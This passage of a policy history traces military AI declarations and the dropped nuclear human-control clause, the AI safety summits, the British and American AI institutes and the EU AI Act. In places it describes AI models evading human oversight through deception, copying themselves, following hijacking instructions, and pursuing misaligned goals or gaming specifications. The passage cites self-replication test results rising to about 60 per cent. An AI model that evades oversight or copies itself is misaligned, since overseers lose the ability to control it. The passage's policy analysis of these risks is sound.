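Armed forces took up the label "responsible AI" at about the same time as civilian bodies. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, traces the military use of the label to a 2018 US Defense Department strategy, which the department followed with five AI principles in 2020. The label was also useful in diplomacy, where the United States preferred voluntary good practice to the treaty on autonomous weapons that many governments and campaigners wanted.

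The State Department published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) that the Netherlands and South Korea had organised. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the declaration's twelve guidelines in full. None is legally binding. Under one of them, states should keep human control over, and involvement in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

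The United States had already accepted this rule for itself. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports in *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) that France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the same commitment in a joint working paper in 2022.

The word "informing" extends the clause to the work that comes before a decision, such as interpreting satellite data that might show an attack. If a president personally ordered a launch because of a warning that no human had checked, the order would satisfy a rule about who makes the decision, but it would probably violate this clause.

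Campaigners were unimpressed by the declaration, mainly because they wanted a treaty. An official of Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The Arms Control Association made the same complaint more mildly in the title of *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023). The complaint concerned autonomous weapons more than the nuclear clause.

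### The two versions compared

None of the ten lettered paragraphs in the revised declaration of November 2023 mentions nuclear weapons. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reprints the paragraphs with a commentary.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over actions critical to decisions on their use | Nothing |
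| Testing | Rigorous testing of safety, security and effectiveness throughout a system's life | Same |
| Systems that keep learning | Monitoring to check that critical safety features still work | Same aim, with monitoring as one possible method |
| Unintended consequences | Systems should be able to detect and avoid them | This ability is an example of a suitable safeguard |
| Deactivation | It should be possible to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves | Deactivation is an example of a suitable response |
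| Human judgement | Part of the care that personnel should take | Not in that paragraph, but still in the one on training, which now mentions automation bias |

The reliability provisions therefore remained, although some became weaker. The ability to deactivate a system went from being a design requirement in February to being one example, in November, of how a state might respond to unintended behaviour.

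The states also kept a provision that senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". AI in nuclear command would presumably count. But Steene and Jenks point out that the provision does not cover the *use* of such systems, which was the subject of the nuclear clause.

The remaining provisions could not replace the nuclear clause, because they set a standard that a good enough machine can meet, while the clause kept people in control however good the machine was. Suppose software checks sensor data for a missile attack 1,000 times a day and raises a false alarm in one check out of a million. That is an excellent test result, but the software would still report a nonexistent attack about once every three years. A person who has to judge the report might catch the mistake, or might approve whatever the software reports, which is the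 automation bias that the November version mentions. Human control is therefore an extra safeguard but does not guarantee that mistakes are caught.

Reliability can even be a reason to remove people from a decision. Steene and Jenks give automatic self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react faster than a human controller could, as an example of a good safeguard. This makes sense for a rocket, because a mistaken activation destroys only the rocket. For nuclear weapons, the same reasoning about speed would favour the automatic response the clause was meant to exclude.

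### Why the clause was removed

Steene worked on the declaration at the Pentagon and was well placed to explain the change, but the commentary does not mention the clause or its removal. The most specific explanation comes from Michael Depp of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He writes in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) that many of the states that signed were reluctant to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. A government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons may feel that a rule for launching them responsibly implies that launching them can be acceptable.

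If Depp is right, part of the opposition to the clause came from states that took nuclear catastrophe very seriously. In the EU expert group, by contrast, some members did not believe that AGI posed any risk. The nuclear case also shows that a catastrophic risk can drop out of a text without anyone calling it speculative.

In February 2023 the United States hoped that other countries would also sign up to the nuclear provision, as the DefenseScoop headline *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* reflects. By late October it had not announced any endorsements. On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the number at 47 later that month, and the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz later put it at 51 in an article published by the 315th Airlift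 Wing. Horowitz said the declaration's norms were ones that "all countries should be able to get behind". In April 2023 CNAS (2023) had already praised the broad wording of most of the guidelines because many countries could easily agree to it.

The rise from none to 51 doesn't prove that the clause had been the obstacle, because American diplomats also had eight more months to make their case and renegotiated much of the other wording.

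Removing the clause had little immediate practical effect. Most of the states that signed have no nuclear weapons, so it would have required nothing of them, and the United States and the United Kingdom had already made the commitment elsewhere. Depp also expected little effect on US policy. But the signatories promised to carry out the declaration's measures, publish information about their progress and keep meeting, and those promises no longer covered the nuclear commitment. Depp called it an "orphaned" provision and suggested raising it in the regular talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, then with India, Pakistan and Israel.

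### Where the commitment went next

The commitment reappeared within a year, though not always with the same scope.

| Date | Text | What people should control | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | REAIM *Blueprint for Action*, Seoul | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | 61 states, including the United States but not China |
| November 2024 | US–China statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China |
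| December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | 118 in favour, 9 against, 44 abstentions |
| February 2026 | REAIM *Pathways to Action*, A Coruña | No nuclear provision | 45 states, without the United States or China |
| May 2026 | Drafts for the nuclear non-proliferation treaty conference | Human-control wording, later dropped | No final document |

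The Seoul document is the best evidence that the removal in 2023 was avoidable. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the summit adopted the commitment, and South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 supporting states, more than the declaration had attracted without the commitment. The drafters added that the commitment was without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. This wording addresses the objection Depp reported, because it lets a government support the commitment without endorsing nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect, since some states may find it easier to support the outcome of an international summit than a text written in Washington.

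China had not signed in Seoul, but two months later it agreed with the United States to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This brought in a nuclear power that the declaration had never covered, but it meant giving up the word "informing". Under the narrower wording, AI could select the data, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision.

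In the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by contrast, states demanded human control over whole command systems "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". They also urged nuclear powers to publish policies stating that AI would not by itself initiate decisions on nuclear use. They framed the risks as accidents, citing malfunction, intrusion, bias and misleading outputs. Unusually for that framing, they also warned that these could lead to "catastrophic outcomes", including accidental or unauthorised nuclear use.

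No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS in Singapore. France voted against it, according to the United Nations record, although the resolution noted France's own commitment to human control. The United States also opposed it in committee. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American objection that a broader resolution on military AI could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The same objection may have applied to the nuclear resolution. Nuclear powers may also be willing to describe their own policy in a joint statement but not to let other states demand it of them.

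The outcome document of the February 2026 REAIM summit, REAIM (2026), again left out the commitment. It lists loss of control and escalation among the risks of military AI, and warns that advances towards AGI or superintelligence may outpace assurance methods. It also calls for robust testing, audit trails, incident reporting and interpretability research. It contains more references to catastrophic risk than the 2023 declaration but no rule about nuclear weapons, although the summit's own expert commission had recommended a legally binding agreement on that subject a few months earlier.

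RSIS attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states, which would not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. If the omission was meant to attract more support, it failed. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 supporting states, including the nuclear-armed France, Pakistan and United Kingdom. That is 16 fewer than had supported the Seoul document, which included the nuclear commitment.

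In May 2026 the members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons considered similar language at their review conference. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that it had unusually broad support, including from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and it was removed from the draft. The conference still ended without an agreed document.

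Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. The votes on the UN resolution provide some support for this, but the conference provides less, because InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the language in earlier drafts. When a conference works by consensus, one determined objector can get a sentence removed, as was also possible in the EU expert group.

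On balance, removing the clause in 2023 moved the commitment more than it weakened it. The commitment gained supporters in 2024, and China accepted part of it. The later setbacks have other plausible causes, including Russian opposition and a change in American policy under President Trump. By mid-2026, several nuclear powers still had a stated policy of human control, but they had not accepted it as a binding rule, and their promises differed.

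### "Responsible AI" in the 2026 defence strategy

The reliability provisions that survived in 2023 faced a less certain future in the United States, which had written them. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, issued a new AI strategy in a memo of 9 January 2026. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and included a section "clarifying" responsible AI, subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

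Under that heading, Hegseth rejected diversity, equity and inclusion and barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He also told the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to AI service contracts, and told them to align all existing AI guidance with the memo. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department.

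The definition reasonably requires truthfulness, security and legality, but it does not mention testing, detecting unintended behaviour or deactivation. Elsewhere in the memo, Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department was to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. In the 2023 declaration, the United States had promised rigorous testing within well-defined uses, which is hard to reconcile with a 30-day target and a plan to let three million personnel experiment with general-purpose models.

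Hegseth justified this by arguing that military AI is a race, and he judged the dangers of moving too slowly to be greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" here probably means whether AI systems do what people intend. If so, Hegseth acknowledged the researchers' concern and decided that speed mattered more. A slow military can lose lives and wars, but the memo doesn't estimate the risks of moving slowly or of imperfect alignment, and it makes no exception for systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

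The public text of the memo does not mention nuclear weapons, so it neither repeats nor withdraws the commitment to human control. Its "AI-first" policy nevertheless affects the nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes their commander, who cited the policy in March 2026 and described AI as "now integral" to the command's mission, where it helps analyse and interpret vast amounts of data. The clause of February 2023 would require human control over that analysis where it informs decisions about nuclear use, whereas the wording agreed with China in 2024 covers only the decision itself.

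## The AI summits and the British and American safety institutes

In London on 1 November 2023, Vice President Harris announced an American AI safety institute and said that 32 states had endorsed the military declaration without its nuclear clause. That day, representatives of 28 countries and the EU were meeting at Bletchley Park, where they agreed on a declaration that named "catastrophic" harm from AI. The word did not appear in the declarations of the next three summits, and in 2025 the British and American governments took "safety" out of the names of their institutes. But both institutes kept testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. The governments instead cut work on bias and fairness, the reverse of what had happened in the EU guidelines and NIST's framework.

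### The Bletchley Declaration

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, pressed for strong wording before the summit. A Bloomberg report in Fortune (2023) described a draft in which countries would recognise the potential for "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI. The final text from the AI Safety Summit (2023) referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most significant capabilities". The negotiators made the harm sound slightly worse and the capabilities slightly less alarming, and kept the word "catastrophic". The United States and China both accepted the final text. Negotiations in the EU expert group and on military AI had removed content of this kind.

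The countries named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as two sources of harm. They were most concerned about "frontier" AI, which they defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. This definition probably made agreement easier, because a government could accept it without believing that AGI was possible. The EU's experts had split on that question.

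The declaration also used the usual vocabulary of trustworthy AI. The countries wanted AI to be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and they called fairness, bias, privacy and transparency critically important issues. The declaration openly stated worries about both discrimination and loss of control.

The commitments were light, and some critics accused the summit of safety-washing. The countries resolved to identify shared risks, develop their own policies in response, support a network of safety research and meet again in 2024. No government had to restrict a model or spend money. One agreement did produce a lasting report on the state of the science, which Britain commissioned from a group under Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. The group published its first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

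### Weapons and discrimination in one executive order

Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". Unlike the declaration, it put duties on companies. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government about their training plans, their safety test results, and how they protected their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Until officials set a better threshold, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many.

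The order also defined a class of "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of the risk:

- making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks
- permitting the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation

The last example put part of the researchers' original worry into a legal definition. The 2023 national research plan had named existential risk from AGI, but only as a subject for more research.

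Other sections of the order dealt with discrimination in hiring, housing and criminal justice, and with privacy, consumers and workers. Covering both everyday and catastrophic harms gave a wide range of groups a reason to support the order, but it also meant that objections to one part could lead to the repeal of the whole. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. That complaint has no obvious connection to biological weapons or to models that deceive their overseers. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule the previous September that would require regular reports from developers, but had not finished it.

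### What the institutes were for

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, do research and share information. It would not be a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would have no responsibility for decisions about releasing one. The government set four priorities for its early evaluations:

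- Dual-use capabilities: how far a model could help criminals and other malicious users, for instance in cyberattacks, chemistry, biology or disinformation.
- Societal impacts: privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination, and effects on democracy.
- Safety and security of the system: how easily people can break a model's safeguards or steal its weights.
- Loss of control: whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt to attempts to intervene.

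The government wrote that some experts feared loss of control, "with potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". It then said that its evaluations would seek to avoid "such accidents". This is the accident framing, but the government still stated the size of the harm and the mechanism, which the OECD's provision for overriding a system did not. It also admitted that evaluations might not reveal the limits of a model's capabilities or show that safeguards work, a caveat that matters most for tests of deception.

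Bias was part of the UK AI Safety Institute's remit from the start. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* mentions only one technical tool as an example, a way to check training data for bias.

The American institute was part of NIST and had an equally broad remit. It described its work as advancing AI safety "across the spectrum of risks", including risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models, and by the end of that year it and the British institute had jointly tested one model from each company.

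### From Seoul to New Delhi

The next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced two main texts. In the leaders' text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), ten countries and the EU made safety one of three "inter-related goals", alongside innovation and inclusivity. They supported creating safety institutes but did not mention catastrophe or say what the institutes should guard against.

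A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went into far more detail in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They wrote about "severe" rather than "catastrophic" risks, but they explained what they meant. One such risk was a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" by manipulation and deception, by getting round safeguards, or by copying and adapting itself without permission.

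The word "propensity" matters here because a test of capability shows what a model can do when asked, whereas the shutdown argument of Russell and colleagues is about what a system might do unasked. The ministers' text therefore came closer to the researchers' worry than the Bletchley Declaration had, but because its adjective was milder, counting the word "catastrophic" would not show this.

The ministers also planned to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as a central result of the meeting. China took part in the session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Separately, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government said the companies would take advice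 from governments and safety institutes on when to consider risks unmanageable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This promise resembles the stop clause in NIST's framework and has the same weakness, which is that each company sets its own limit.

The Paris summit of February 2025 did not produce the thresholds. In the summit's statement, governments commended the work at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments from those meetings. The risks they promised to keep working on were those to the integrity of information. Most of the text was about work, energy, the needs of developing countries and wider access to AI.

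| | Is catastrophe named? | What did states commit to? | Who signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes, "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Shared research, national policies and another meeting | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China; New Zealand joined later |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | No | Support for safety institutes and cooperation between them | 10 countries and the EU |
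| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Not by that word, but "severe risks" include weapons and evasion of oversight | Proposals for risk thresholds before the Paris summit | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | No | Wider access, sustainable AI, and work on transparency and information integrity | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, including China but not the United States or Britain |
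| New Delhi, February 2026 | No | Nothing binding; states "take note" of voluntary initiatives | 91 countries and organisations by 24 February, including the United States, China and Britain |

The Paris summit disappointed safety researchers. Bengio wrote that the science called for leaders to take major risks much more seriously and that the summit had missed the chance to do so. Dario Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and by then head of the AI company Anthropic, also called it a missed opportunity and wanted future meetings to spend more time on security risks and the speed of progress. Anthropic sells AI, so his remark was not neutral, but such a company has little commercial reason to ask governments for more attention to its products' dangers.

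The French organisers had deliberately chosen a wider agenda. They called the event an "action" summit and gave it five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust. Business Standard reports that the summit called for urgent action on inequalities and for help to developing countries in building their own capacity. The case for a broader agenda is serious, because a country with little access to AI has reasons to care about more than the risks of models built in California. The broader agenda also helps explain why the text attracted twice as many countries as Bletchley's. But governments could have kept the thresholds as well by adding a paragraph to the text.

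The two governments that refused to sign had different complaints. Britain wanted more practical clarity on global governance and thought the text did too little on national security. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and warned against excessive regulation. Adding a passage on catastrophic risk might have helped to satisfy Britain, but it would hardly have persuaded the United States to sign.

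The United States did endorse the declaration from New Delhi a year later. Fortune (2026) described that summit as strong on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". The text of the AI Impact Summit (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". One sentence resembles a weaker version of a sentence from Bletchley. In 2023, governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of the potential risks was "especially urgent". In 2026, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The declaration still included reliability language, calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" mainly as a way to build trust and increase benefits.

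The New Delhi declaration is the clearest dilution in the series, although its number of supporters kept growing. GDN Online initially counted 86 countries and two organisations, and noted the lack of concrete commitments. Three more countries later joined, according to the Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Companies also made voluntary promises in New Delhi. The first concerned data on how people use AI, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), whereas in Seoul companies had promised to decide when a model was too dangerous to release.

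### The planned Manchester Compact

Switzerland is due to host the next summit of the series in Geneva in 2027, but Britain has meanwhile taken the subject of control to the G20, whose presidency it holds that year. On 30 November 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a plan for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

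- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The list opens with "AI does what we want", which nearly repeats the 2015 open letter's explanation of robust and beneficial AI. Unlike the letter's signatories, Burnham also gave the reason for concern, warning that AI could soon improve itself without human direction, in ways people may be unable to understand or control.

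The compact is still only a proposal. The British institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where other governments can discuss them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. The G20 works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia, which had opposed a reference to human control at the nuclear non-proliferation conference six months earlier.

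### The renamings of 2025

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would address the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to the Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, a new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

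Dropping bias was a real change, because it had been one of the institute's founding subjects. Freedom of speech had not been among the four evaluation priorities of 2023, and the government probably ruled it out to address a political suspicion that "AI safety" meant policing opinions. The announcement's list of threats also omitted loss of control, so someone who read only the announcement might have concluded that the institute had narrowed its work to threats from criminals and terrorists.

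In March 2025 WIRED's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove "Ideological Bias" From Powerful Models* reported that NIST had sent the American safety institute's research partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

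Lutnick told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and malign influence, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Bias; the government also ruled out work on freedom of speech | Fairness and individual rights |
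| Kept | Misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons | The same |
| Added | Fraud and child sexual abuse | Foreign AI systems, ideological bias, and opposition to regulation abroad |
| Loss of control | Missing from the announcement, but work on it continued and grew | Missing from the list of risks, with some traces in work on the security of AI agents |

The White House gave CAISI a larger role a month later, in the Action Plan of July 2025. It warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new national security risks, in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI was to work with the developers of frontier models to evaluate them for these risks. It was also to keep the tests up to date and help recruit leading researchers. The passage keeps two of the three examples in Biden's order almost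 unchanged but omits the third, a model that evades human control.

Lutnick's word "demonstrable" may explain the difference. NIST had used a similar rule in its generative AI profile, which concentrated on risks that already had evidence behind them. An examiner can demonstrate that a model gives useful advice on making a toxin, but until recently had little evidence that a model would escape its limits. That had changed by October 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. CAISI would now have reason under its own rule to take up the subject.

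CAISI had already moved a little in that direction in January 2026, when it asked the public how to secure AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. The questions were mostly about attackers who hijack an agent, but the request also covered models that game their specifications or pursue misaligned goals when no attacker is present, so it treated the vacuum cleaner problem as a matter of computer security.

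### Money, staff and tests in Britain

British spending does not suggest that the government was winding down the institute when it renamed it. The institute began in 2023 as a task force with £100 million. In early 2024, as the AI Safety Institute, it had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which works closely with the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

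In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, and £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI against biological threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed safety last in its summary, after spreading AI's opportunities and helping British companies grow. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the government argued that the economic benefits would arrive only if services and infrastructure could withstand AI-enabled threats. The OECD had similarly linked trust to adoption in 2019, but its members committed no comparable sum.

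The Prime Minister's Office says the Budget includes £500 million of new spending on testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. If the institute's £120 million is part of this total, it makes up a little under a quarter. Much of the rest would pay for defences that a government would need against any competent hacker.

The institute's spending is better evidence of how it treats loss of control. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. The fund was about the size of NSF's entire Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, and it explicitly targeted the problem that NSF's first eleven projects had mostly addressed indirectly.

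The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, included tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. Models' success rate rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. The institute was thus still measuring one of the abilities it had listed under loss of control at its founding, although these controlled tests of capability do not show that any model tries to spread.

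Much of the published work concerns misuse. In a comparison on its website, the AI Security Institute found that recent models with freely downloadable weights were as good at cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The narrower gap matters for policy because a company can withdraw a closed model or block a user, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

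Some of the societal work continued. The institute published a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, a subject that the founding paper listed alongside bias and democracy. Persuasion is easier to present as a security problem than discrimination is, because a hostile state could exploit it. A hiring tool that treats women unfairly has no foreign adversary behind it, and the institute is now unlikely to evaluate one.

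By late 2026 the institute was writing about loss of control more directly than its predecessor had. In October it published guidance on gaps in the evaluation of frontier models, which Daws (2026) covers in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. On 30 November the government published a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) to Burnham. The Straits Times quotes the institute as saying that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", a view the institute called highly uncertain. The institute also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

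The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains how AI self-improvement works and describes its early stages as current practice. AI agents already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, although people still set priorities and judge the results. More capable AI can do more of this research, which can in turn produce more capable AI. The institute is concerned that dangerous capabilities in hacking or biology could arrive before anyone has measured them or developed safeguards, and that each generation of AI would do more to shape the next. The second concern is close to footnote 20 of the EU expert group's draft from eight years earlier.

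The institute's weak point is that it has no legal power to demand a model and depends on companies to provide one. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The institute's testing still has value after one missed model, but because companies can skip it, the institute is poorly placed to catch the release that matters most. Two months after Mythos 5.1 came out, Burnham was still offering companies the institute's help and asking them to be transparent.

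### The American centre and the 2026 task force

The American effort has been smaller. Congress allowed the safety institute up to $10 million in 2024, about a sixteenth of the $161 million Britain added for its institute in October 2026. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the sums come from different years and probably cover different periods. The American centre can also draw on other agencies, including the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories.

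CAISI's best-known early evaluation, in September 2025, covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. It also counted how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. The US government was therefore still measuring bias, but CAISI measured the political slant of a rival's models, whereas its predecessor's remit had included the rights of individuals.

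The evaluation was useful to anyone choosing a model, and resistance to hijacking also matters for catastrophic misuse. But its findings mostly favoured American products, which suited CAISI's mandate to promote American innovation. That mandate gives CAISI a weaker incentive to publish bad news about American models, and the most capable models, where catastrophic risks would most likely appear first, are American.

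On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a further body, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The *Washington Examiner* reported this in *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force"...* (2026). The name is weak evidence of an interest in the most capable systems, because NIST used "super intelligence" for ordinary security work a month later. The choice of leader is more informative, because it puts AI with the agencies that watch foreign threats. Those agencies know things about weapons that no company or university can know, which was one of Britain's original arguments for having the government test AI. They are also used to looking for hostile actors, but a model could resist shutdown without one being involved. If the task force examines that problem, it may well keep the results secret, which would leave outside researchers unable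 to check them.

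## The EU AI Act and its rules on systemic risk

The AI Act lets the European Commission compel an AI company to hand over information or give access to a model, a power that neither the British institute nor the American centre has. The Act grew out of the trustworthy AI guidelines of 2019. The first proposal, in April 2021, had no rules for the most capable AI models, and legislators added them in 2023. A voluntary code from July 2025 requires every developer who signs its safety chapter to assess four risks, one of which is loss of control. By the end of 2026 the EU had postponed much of the older part of the Act, which covers particular uses of AI, and was preparing its first investigations under the newer rules for the most capable models.

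### A bill about uses

The Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020, ten months after the guidelines. It welcomed the guidelines' seven requirements and proposed to turn several of them into law, but only for "high-risk" AI. AI would generally count as high-risk if both the sector, such as health care, and the particular use carried significant risks. The suggested duties covered training data, records, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. No duty addressed the long-term risks that the expert group had left in a closing paragraph of the guidelines.

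The full proposal of April 2021 also sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, set detailed requirements for high-risk ones such as hiring, credit and policing, set transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes, and placed no new requirements on the rest. The Commission wrote in its explanatory memorandum that it had derived the high-risk requirements from the expert group's guidelines. The proposal restored some of the red lines, including a ban on social scoring by public authorities.

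They did not reintroduce catastrophic risk. The closest provision, on human oversight, required that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar. This repeated the earlier idea of an emergency stop, without suggesting that a capable system might have a reason to avoid being stopped.

The bill also had a gap. Every duty depended on a system's intended purpose, so less of the bill applied to developers of more general models. A company that sold software for ranking job applicants would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but a company that trained a large language model had no single purpose to declare, since customers might use the model for recipes, legal advice or computer code.

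### The additions of 2022 and 2023

Some people noticed the gap before ChatGPT made it obvious. The Future of Life Institute asked legislators in 2021 to cover general-purpose AI, and national governments discussed this throughout 2022. They agreed their joint position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That position would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems because somebody might put them to a high-risk use, so the rules still depended on how a system might be used.

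The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed duties for developers of foundation models, regardless of how the models were used. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected and called for developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Two model developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules. In December, the negotiators reached a compromise under which all developers of general-purpose models would have some documentation duties, and developers of the most capable models would also have to address "systemic risk".

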